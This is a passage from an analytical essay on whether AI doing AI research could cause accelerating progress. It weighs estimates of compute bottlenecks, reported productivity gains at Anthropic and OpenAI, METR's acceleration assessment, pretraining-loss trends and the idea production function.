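When the relative price of compute halves, compute per employee should double if σ is 1 and stay the same if σ is 0. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, halving the price would multiply compute per employee by six. Thinking and compute would be strong substitutes, so a company could keep speeding up research just by adding AI researchers.

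They then considered the possibility that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. They measured the supply of these near-frontier experiments as:

x × research compute / training compute

Here x represents how well researchers can extrapolate. If tests at a thousandth of full size are informative enough, x is 1,000. With this measure in place of raw compute, the estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, more thinking would add nothing without more near-frontier experiments.

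The estimates differ because computation became cheaper while near-frontier experiments became more expensive. Training runs grew so quickly that the price of an experiment at a fixed fraction of their size rose faster than wages. Over the same period, wages fell as a share of spending. If researchers need raw compute, companies were shifting money towards an input that was getting cheaper, as they would if it could replace staff. But if researchers need near-frontier experiments, companies were spending a larger share on them even as their price rose relative to wages, as they would if nothing could replace those experiments.

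The data are too weak to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This could bias both estimates if the true ratio changed over time, though not if it was constant at a different level. The assumption is a particular problem for the near-frontier estimate, because it means that the number of near-frontier experiments changes only if extrapolation improves. That estimate then reflects only how staff numbers changed with prices, after adjusting for the size of training runs. The staff numbers included people who did no research, and many of the wage figures came from job advertisements and salary websites.

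The ratio is doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and that experiments used the rest.

The evidence for strong substitution also depends on which years of data are included and how compute prices are calculated. The estimate of 2.58 falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different calculation of compute prices, though Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar. At 0.89, thinking and compute are weak complements, although with equal weights the ceiling would still be about 300 times today's pace. The near-frontier estimate stayed close to or below zero in the same checks.

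The choice between the two estimates has large consequences. Whitfill and Wu argue that if σ is below 1, AI researchers on fixed compute could cause an explosion only under a condition they find implausible: each discovery would have to make the next so much easier that human researchers could have caused an explosion by themselves.

Both have since written a paper with Cunningham and colleagues that describes their earlier findings as inconclusive. The paper suggests giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, or, more cheaply, asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Ho and Whitfill also propose randomised compute budgets. An experiment with AI agents as the labour would cost less than one with people, and it could cover a much wider range than any factory study.

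### Could AI researchers get round the shortage?

Near-frontier experiments would matter much less if small experiments could predict the results of large ones. Suppose a company has enough experiment compute for one full-size training run a year. If runs that use a thousandth of that compute are informative enough, its researchers can do a thousand of them a year instead. AI researchers who could learn as much from runs that use a ten-thousandth could do ten thousand on the same chips.

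Davidson finds support for this in recent history. Over the past ten years, training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world has been able to run fewer near-frontier experiments. If these experiments had been the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it didn't.

The historical argument is weaker than it looks, because the number of researchers was also growing, and larger training runs were making existing ideas such as the Transformer more valuable. Cunningham and colleagues use the work of Gundlach and colleagues to estimate algorithmic progress at about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at frontier scale. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate from very small runs and could probably learn to do it better, but nobody knows how much better.

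If researchers had no new hardware, they would have less need for ideas that work only at ever larger scales. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers might instead look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as university labs already do to some extent. Past progress may have favoured large scales partly because companies expected to keep growing.

There is more direct evidence for the benefit of choosing experiments better. In the formula, getting twice as much from each experiment has the same effect as doubling the compute, so it raises the ceiling itself. In the *TasteVal* tests, Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempts with less than half the experiment compute. Getting 2.3 times as much from each experiment would raise a ceiling of 4 to about 9. Forethought also cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times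 as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but the factory studies measured only the effect of more workers, and better workers may well depend less on extra equipment.

Choosing experiments well can save only a limited amount of compute. Even when AI researchers end failing runs early and nearly always pick the best available test, they still have to run that test. If ideas get harder to find, they will need more tests for each improvement, and progress on fixed compute will slow.

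Better software can reduce the compute each experiment needs. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at the old level of capability. Davidson thinks this undermines the sceptics' case, because it assumes that one essential input stays fixed.

Whether more efficient training lets a company run more experiments depends on how it uses the compute it saves. Suppose a full-size training run takes 100 units of compute, and an improvement means that 50 units now produce the same model. If the company keeps building models of that capability, its experiments take half as much compute. But if it uses all 100 units to train a more capable model, a full-size test for the next one also takes 100 units, and the company can run no more of them than before. Chan and colleagues therefore note that better algorithms don't by themselves remove the bottleneck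 that Whitfill and Wu describe. A company could hold capability steady for a while and put the saved compute into research, but it would then have to wait for the more capable AI researchers that recursive improvement depends on.

Some improvements need few experiments or none. Programmers can check with little computation whether a faster version of existing code gives the same results, and better tools can make a finished model more useful without retraining it. Davidson argues that progress can continue as long as one such route remains, whereas in the formula both inputs are essential. He imagines unlimited AI researchers replacing experiments by doing a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. But AI researchers also run on chips, so this would take far more computation than running the experiment.

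The easy routes may also yield only limited gains. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code that already gets half the possible performance out of a chip, which can become at most twice as fast. They also consider a model whose cost comes from two necessary processes, only one of which AI can improve. If each accounts for half the cost, making one free only halves the total. Progress then speeds up briefly and stalls until AI can improve the other process too.

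The economist Charles Jones suggested in 2003 that a shortage of equipment limits production mainly in the short run, until people invent methods that make better use of plentiful labour. Forethought applies this idea to AI researchers, who might reorganise their work in days or weeks. That may be optimistic, because a company would have to run experiments to find out whether a method that uses fewer of them still produces good models.

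Davidson considers a ceiling below 10 times today's pace implausible and one below 30 times somewhat implausible, so he thinks σ is most likely between 5/6 and 1. He reached these estimates by thinking through possible workarounds and discussing them with AI researchers, which isn't independent evidence that the workarounds would succeed. He gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could increase effective training compute 100,000-fold in less than a year despite the shortage of compute.

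### How much faster must people work to double AI progress?

Anthropic and Ryan Greenblatt give very different estimates of how much more productive researchers would have to be to double the overall pace of AI progress. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its researchers thought Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. It estimated that doubling the pace would require them to be about 40 times as productive, roughly ten times the reported uplift. Greenblatt replied in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that about five times would be enough.

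Greenblatt asks how much faster employees would have to do everything, including meetings and thinking, to match what they now achieve with AI. He then converts that speed-up into overall progress:

1. Algorithmic progress is proportional to (speed of labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45. If employees work four times as fast with the same compute, it becomes about 2.15 times as fast.
2. Algorithms account for about two thirds of AI progress, and larger training runs for the other third, which continues at its old pace. Overall progress is then 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75 times as fast.
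3. To double overall progress, algorithms would have to improve 2.5 times as fast, which takes labour about 5.3 times as fast.

By the same calculation, a 40-fold speed-up would make AI progress more than five times as fast. Greenblatt guessed the exponents, and he considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour. His formula is the σ = 1 case, which has no ceiling, though he relies on it only for increases of less than 30-fold. The next table keeps his assumption that algorithms supply two thirds of progress and varies his other assumptions.

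| Assumption | Speed-up of labour needed to double AI progress |
|---|---|
| σ = 1, labour exponent 0.7 | 3.7× |
| σ = 1, labour exponent 0.55 (Greenblatt's guess) | 5.3× |
| σ = 1, labour exponent 1/3 (Ho and Whitfill's weights) | 16× |
| σ = 1, labour exponent 0.3 | 21× |
| σ = 5/6, equal weights | 7.7× |
| σ = 2/3, equal weights | 14× |
| σ = 0.5, equal weights | impossible |

Anthropic's figure of 40 would follow from equal weights and a σ of about 0.6. It is pessimistic but not absurd, because that σ is within the range economists have found in other industries. The answer also depends on how much of AI progress comes from algorithms. If algorithms contribute a little under half, as the figures from Genewein and colleagues imply, Greenblatt's exponents require a speed-up of about eight times. Redwood Research gives a similar figure for the AI Futures Project's model.

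Part of the disagreement may come from measuring different things. An employee who completes four times as many tasks with AI may be doing some that were not worth doing before, so the gain may be smaller than from working four times as fast. Greenblatt guessed that the true speed-up was only about 1.5 times. If Anthropic's survey overstates the speed-up to that extent, an answer of 40 might correspond to a much smaller speed-up in his sense.

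### Tasks that stay slow

Greenblatt measures speedup as if everything an employee does sped up equally, but AI speeds up some tasks far more than others. Benjamin Jones models this difference in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). In his model, AI's effect on a research field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow the work. He uses the model to work out the "marginal returns to intelligence" in fields from cancer treatment to software design.

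Once AI is fast at some tasks, extending it to others speeds up a project more than making it faster still. Suppose people do all the tasks in a project one after another, and AI then takes over half of the work at ten times their speed. The project goes 1.8 times as fast. Making the AI a hundred times as fast as people raises this only to 2.0, while letting it do three quarters of the work at the original tenfold speed raises it to 3.1.

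*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies a similar distinction to recursive improvement. In its model, better technology produces more AI research from each unit of compute and also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The model omits experiment compute, though the paper acknowledges that it could be a strong complement to research labour. A shortage of experiments could therefore limit progress even after AI had taken over every human task.

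The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects frictions like these to keep progress closer to linear than exponential. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he accepts that AI systems now help build their successors, but he thinks a growing share of the effort will be wasted as companies add agents and compute. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as how accurately a model predicts text, but leading researchers have to make many ideas work together. Lambert says that in the later stages of training, over 90% of the challenge is getting the last one to three per cent of performance without damaging the model's other abilities.

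Lambert also doubts that companies will let AI control billions of dollars of compute. People will still argue over which projects get resources, and their decisions will take time no matter how fast the AI researchers think.

Measurements of agents support his point about narrow optimisation. Cunningham and colleagues report that agents on the NanoGPT speedrun find cheap improvements at first, but their results level off once a run has cost a few thousand dollars. Returns to spending on human labour decline much more slowly.

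Lambert's doubts about managing large numbers of agents have held up less well. He thought few people could come up with 300 or 400 tasks a day for agents, and that AI models would soon have the same problem. Yet about 10,000 agents worked together on the Navier–Stokes proof. But that proof needed no training runs, so it isn't evidence against his claim that the final bottleneck will be the intuition of the best few researchers and the time it takes to run experiments.

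Companies can also shift compute between AI researchers and experiments. Cunningham and colleagues say OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The company evidently thinks more AI labour is worth the chips. But chips running AI researchers can't run experiments at the same time, so if experiments are already the scarcer input, moving more chips to AI researchers will slow progress.

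## How much faster has AI made research so far?

By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both published figures on how much of their research work AI does. These figures measure activity, which can grow enormously while progress hardly changes, as in the example of the laboratory that had 2,000 ideas but could test only 200. Other evidence covers what AI has discovered or how well it does on research problems set by people. Only evidence on how fast AI is improving can give a progress multiplier, and such evidence is scarcer.

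### How much of the work does AI do?

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its agents put in 3.1 workdays for every human workday. The same month, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported that AI did 26% of work autonomously in August, up from 1% in March.

Neither figure converts directly into a speed-up. If people still had to do 74% of the work at their old pace, they would finish everything about 1.35 times as fast. If an agent's workday were worth as much as a person's, OpenAI would have 4.1 times as much research labour, and its algorithmic progress would be about 2.2 times as fast, using exponents Ryan Greenblatt guessed. The first calculation probably understates AI's effect, because AI also helps with the work people still do. The OpenAI estimate is probably too high, because a company with cheap agents gives them many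 tasks that weren't worth a person's time.

Anthropic reported that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. If engineers used to spend half their time writing code and half deciding what to build and checking that it worked, they could finish only twice as many projects even if writing code took no time at all. In that case, an eightfold rise would mean that AI also sped up the other half of the job, or that engineers now merge more code for each useful result. Anthropic acknowledges that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

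Estimates of time saved have a similar problem. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do the same. But no one would have spent four years on it, and the fixes may be worth much less than four years of an engineer's time.

In surveys, researchers make the comparison themselves. The fourfold gain in productivity that Anthropic reported for Claude Mythos Preview was the median answer in a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which excludes some low-value extra work, but Anthropic still expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. By the autumn, informal estimates from its staff had risen to about twelvefold.

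There are good reasons to distrust such answers. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR's research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no".

METR has since run an experiment that doesn't depend on anyone's impression, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as people with Opus 4.6 did in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

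Both groups had AI, so 1.8 is the gain from one model to a later one. If Opus 4.6 already made people twice as fast as they would be alone, Fable 5 would make them 3.6 times as fast. The pilot had one task with a clear score, so it can't show how much faster a whole research programme would go. But a company could repeat this design with every new model and a wider range of tasks, which would give much better evidence than another survey.

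### How good is AI at set research problems?

Anthropic gives each new model the same task of making the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible without failing any correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

This doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its models 52 times as fast. The test starts from code with a lot of room for improvement, whereas engineers have spent years tuning the code for the company's largest training runs. On the NanoGPT speedrun, where people have also removed many inefficiencies, agents' gains soon level off. Models may also have read about earlier speed-ups during training, so a high score can come partly from recalling known methods as well as inventing new ones.

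Anthropic's automated research project of April 2026 came closer to testing whether AI can have ideas. It concerned weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. Researchers score a method by how much of the gap it closes between the weak teacher's performance (0%) and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers (100%). Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. A team of Claude agents, which proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared findings, closed 97%.

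The agents worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of compute. Two people working ordinary hours for a week put in about 80 hours, so the agents got four times as far with roughly ten times as much working time. That isn't evidence that an agent finds ideas faster per hour than a person, although the comparison may understate the agents' speed because the last part of a gap is usually the hardest to close. Two people couldn't have supplied 800 hours in a week, so the agents' advantage may have come mostly from there being more of them and from each working longer hours.

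People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rule. The agents came up with ideas that worked without human help, but the winning method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, which is a common risk with small experiments. Anthropic therefore couldn't simply put those ideas into its next model.

METR tests public models on a wider range of tasks. Its main measure in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is the time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled person when a model can complete it in half of its attempts. The time horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year. The best public models have a horizon of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually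 do at least as well as the skilled people tested.

A tenfold longer time horizon lets people delegate larger pieces of work and check on them less often, but it doesn't make research ten times as fast. The time saved depends on how much of a project consists of such pieces and how long the rest takes.

Open-ended work is still harder for AI, but findings about its weaknesses can go out of date within months. At Anthropic, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions, counting a session as a success if the user got the result without having to correct the agent. Kinniment and colleagues also found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score. But Jaffe and Sherburn found that Opus 5.0's advantage in research taste disappeared when they withheld the scoring method,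 so a model that does well when it knows the goal may still be poor at working out what the goal should be.

### The mathematical discoveries of 2026

AI's largest discoveries so far have been in mathematics and theoretical computer science. In October 2026, models at OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many results in computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n variables can be set to true or false to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps. People had found faster methods, but the hypothesis was that every method needs at least 2^(δn) steps for some fixed δ above zero. The new algorithms need only 2^(o(n)) steps, where the exponent grows more slowly than n.

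OpenAI released its refutation on 26 October with a computer-checked proof. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model had found the core of its own algorithm ten days earlier with no human input. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described how researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

In November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. The school method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ operations. Decades of work had lowered the best known exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to reach 2 eventually. As Maier explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), OpenAI had published the faster method in October, and the November proof was that no method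 can do better. In the same month, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where the zeros of the zeta function lie.

These are large insights by ordinary standards, and they show that AI can do more than make small improvements to existing work. But they don't count towards the insight rate in AI research unless they make AI systems more capable or cheaper. The new matrix method looks the most promising, because neural networks spend most of their computation multiplying matrices. However, its exponent describes how computation grows as matrices become very large, and earlier record-setting methods had such large overheads that nobody used them in practice.

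AI settled three famous questions in about two months, but this is weak evidence of a lasting rate. The questions were famous because people had failed to settle them for decades, so they belong to a backlog of problems just beyond human reach, and AI may not keep up this pace. Companies also choose which problems to attack and announce their successes, so outsiders can't tell how many attempts failed. A better test would compare how quickly AI answers newly posed questions with how long mathematicians usually take.

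The 3-SAT result also provides some evidence on how much the ideas of different companies' models overlap. Anthropic's model found its algorithm before OpenAI published, so it didn't copy the published proof. Both companies had used computing power on the same problem, and the field gained one main result instead of two. Their models may tend to produce similar ideas, or the companies may have picked the same famous problem, as human mathematicians often do. Either way, adding up each company's discoveries would overstate the field's progress.

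Success in mathematics may not carry over to AI research, because checking a proof is much cheaper than testing an idea about AI. Suppose one attempt in a thousand succeeds. If a computer can check each attempt for a dollar, finding a success costs $1,000. If each attempt needs a $10,000 training run, finding a success costs $10 million. An AI can therefore succeed in mathematics while being wrong nearly all the time, but in AI research it has to be right much more often or learn to test its ideas more cheaply.

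A checked proof also stays valid, whereas a change to a training method may look good by luck, or work in a small model and fail in a large one. Even a real improvement may interfere with others the company has already adopted. Mathematical ability should still help with parts of AI research with exact answers, such as finding faster algorithms that provably give the same output, but it helps less with finding out what a neural network will learn.

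### METR's estimate for Anthropic

Estimating a progress multiplier requires comparing how fast AI improves now with how fast it improved before AI did much of the work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attempts this comparison for one company. METR's staff worked on it for 11 weeks between August and October. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they examined test scores for released and unreleased models, data on training compute and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

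METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old pace.

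Other reasonable ways of analysing METR's data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

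The evidence that progress has sped up depends considerably on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump when Mythos arrived and otherwise steady progress. That reading is much harder to defend when the internal models are included. But outsiders can't test those models, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. The published case is weaker than the one METR saw, so readers have to take some of METR's confidence on trust.

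### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

A change of method can make AI improve faster, at least on the kinds of task that suit the method, even without AI doing any of the research. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration that coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, when companies also began to use more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and to let models compute for longer before answering. One of its four measures, based on coding problems that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

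METR tentatively attributed about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the explanation, but thought other factors had probably mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025. METR's reasons for the 80% estimate are redacted.

Karthik Tadepalli disputes that share in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026). Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more experiment compute. Some of the acceleration would then come from the extra compute, and AI's share would be below half. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because experiments use a separate part of the budget.

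Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula for algorithmic progress (labour^0.55 × compute^0.45). If labour and experiment compute both rise to 2.5 times what the old trend would have given, algorithmic progress also becomes 2.5 times as fast. With the extra AI labour alone, it would be about 1.65 times as fast, so by this measure AI accounts for 44% of the increase. With the extra compute alone, it would be about 1.5 times as fast, so removing the AI labour would eliminate about 66% of the increase. About a fifth of the increase occurs only when both inputs rise, and there is no uniquely correct way to divide it between them.

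The next table shows the progress multiplier that each estimate implies if AI caused either 80% or half of the rise above the old pace.

| Estimated pace since October 2025 | Multiplier if AI accounts for 80% | Multiplier if AI accounts for half |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4× (all developers' models) | 1.3× | 1.2× |
| 1.9× (main estimate) | 1.7× | 1.5× |
| 2.8× (top of the 95% interval) | 2.4× | 1.9× |

A multiplier of about 1.2 to 1.7 therefore seems the most reasonable estimate for Anthropic from the public evidence. The baseline is a period when AI already gave researchers some help, so the multiplier compared with no AI would be a little higher. The estimate is far below the fourfold and twelvefold gains that employees report, and the eightfold rise in code.

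Those numbers need not conflict. Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling overall progress takes a much larger increase in research labour. Her calculation resembles Greenblatt's. She assumes that algorithms must improve two to three times as fast and that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so research labour must rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour, and she guesses the increase needed is about ten times.

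As in Greenblatt's calculation, this means employees who work ten times as fast, not ten times as many employees. Cotra notes that ten is surprisingly close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff report. The agreement supports both figures only slightly, since each could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

Cotra and Tadepalli can't both be right about the labour. If Anthropic also gave its researchers much more experiment compute, it needed far less than a tenfold uplift in labour to double its progress. Under Greenblatt's formula, 2.5 times as much of each input was enough. A company could settle much of this disagreement by publishing how much its experiment compute has grown.

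The same figure would help settle the debate about bottlenecks. If thinking and experiment compute have equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, extra thinking alone can at most double the pace of algorithmic progress. Greenblatt thinks that doubling overall progress requires a 2.5-fold rise in that pace. If Anthropic has achieved that rise with little extra experiment compute, the most pessimistic view of the bottleneck is wrong. That view could still be right if Anthropic bought much more compute, or if the true acceleration is only 1.4-fold.

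METR's result surprised some close followers of the question. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. The main estimate is well above that range, though the lower estimates in the table are close to it. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

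Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is reached when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. The company told prospective investors that it might soon reach this threshold, and Cotra reads METR's figures as showing that it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed an early warning threshold, but agrees that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

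### Why has pretraining loss fallen faster?

OpenAI's evidence concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, of models going back to GPT-3.5. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate" coming next. The loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so 50% gives 0.69 and 90% gives 0.11. The published figure is the average loss over many tokens from OpenAI's own code.

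*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to models' pretraining loss over time. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Equivalently, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year, in relative terms, before the change and by about 17% a year after it. The data cover only 13 models, so the later slope is based on few points.

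This measures progress on only one part of AI development. Kaplan (2026) emphasises in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't account for the reinforcement learning that follows. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capabilities. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. The sevenfold change therefore doesn't mean that AI is improving seven times as fast.

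Much of the ratio is due to slow progress in the earlier years. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while later stages of training produced most of the gains. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3. A company that returns to a neglected part of its work can easily multiply its previous rate of progress there.

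Scaling laws, the formulas that relate loss to computing power, point the same way. In a typical one,

loss = minimum + A × C^(−α)

C is effective compute, and A and α are constants. Each doubling of C removes the same fraction of the loss that remains above the minimum. If compute grows at a steady exponential rate, the loss should therefore fall more and more slowly, and a sudden speedup in that decline needs another explanation.

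Over a small range, a fall seven times as steep requires effective compute to grow about seven times as fast on a logarithmic scale. If OpenAI's effective compute for pretraining had been growing tenfold a year, as estimated for the industry as a whole, it would now have to grow more than ten-million-fold a year, which is absurd. If it had been growing only 1.5-fold a year, it would now have to grow about 18-fold, which is possible for a company that uses new hardware and several unused ideas at the same time.

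gw (2026), a LessWrong user, proposes such an explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, its president, then described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw suggests that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied what its human researchers had learned in the meantime, and trained larger models on computing power it already had. None of this requires research done by AI. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks any other explanation should have to be better than this one.

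The timing supports gw about the start of the acceleration. A model released in March began training well before then, and even in March AI was doing only 1% of Anthropic's work autonomously. OpenAI may have been somewhat further ahead, but probably not far enough for its agents to have found most of the improvements. AI could have contributed more to later models. By July OpenAI was using a far larger share of its research compute to run coding models, and the loss kept falling.

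Pachocki seems to expect AI's main contribution to come later. Lorica reports that he thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI helping to make them. If the recent fall in loss is mostly OpenAI catching up, it should slow once the company has used its spare hardware and its two years of accumulated research. If AI researchers are driving it, the loss should keep falling quickly, and it should also fall quickly at other companies that use AI just as heavily, even if they never neglected pretraining.

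The measurement could also explain part of the pattern. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if the company didn't correct for the change, the loss would understate progress over that period and make the later fall look steeper by comparison. This couldn't have produced the fall after February by itself. But Toby Ord has worried that the graph's shape is an artefact, and OpenAI accepts that its test set is small. The test consists of code, so a model could also do better just by training on a larger proportion of code.

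Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against the computation used to train each model. If the newer models had lower losses only because they used more computation, the improvement would be due to hardware and spending. If they had lower losses with the same computation, it would be due to better algorithms or data, but OpenAI would still have to say who found them.

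## When would faster research keep accelerating itself?

If AI has made progress at Anthropic one and a half times as fast as before, the company could stay at that pace, slow down again or keep accelerating. The outcome depends on whether AI researchers improve faster than the remaining ideas get harder to find. Their insight rate can't settle this, however high it is. Suppose an AI needs 100 insights to reach some goal, and starts out finding them at 100 a year:

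- If the rate never changes, the AI needs one year.
- If each insight makes the AI 2% faster at finding the next, it needs about 0.44 years. The first insight takes nearly four days and the last about 12 hours.
- If the AI gains 2% from each insight but each one is also 3% harder to find than the one before, it needs about 1.7 years, and the last insight takes nearly ten days.

Starting at 1,000 insights a year would cut all three durations to a tenth, but it wouldn't turn slowing progress into accelerating progress. Slowing progress can still be fast by human standards. A human workforce that started at ten insights a year, faced the same 3% rise in difficulty and never got any faster would need about 61 years.

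### The condition for acceleration

Economists describe this contest with an idea production function, an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. In the form that Chan and colleagues use, it is:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, for example how much work a chip can do when running it, and dA/dt is how fast A rises. E is the amount of research labour. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is easier to interpret:

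growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

λ again measures how much extra researchers speed up progress, and duplicated work pushes it below 1. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β = 1, once software is twice as good, the same researchers can improve it at only half the percentage rate.

While people do the research, E grows only when companies hire. If AI does all of it on a fixed number of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. E is then proportional to A, so E = kA for some constant k, and the equation becomes:

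growth rate of A = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of software quality now multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because there are twice as many researchers, and divides it by 2^β, because the remaining ideas are harder. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, or in other words if r = λ/β is above 1. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, each doubling makes growth 23% faster. If the two values are the other way round, each doubling makes it 19% slower. At exactly r = 1, software keeps improving at the same percentage rate. In the example with 100 insights, r is about 0.67 when each insight is 3% harder than the last, and it would be 1 if each were only 2% harder. (*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β, which passes 1 at the same point but otherwise gives different numbers.)

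Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, defines r more intuitively as the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research doubles. Their toy model measures research in papers. One AI writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AIs.

If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the two AIs need three months for the next one, the four AIs after them need four and a half, and progress keeps slowing. If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and infinitely many of them would take eight months in total. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress slows only if each doubling takes more than twice as many papers as the one before.

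### Estimates of r

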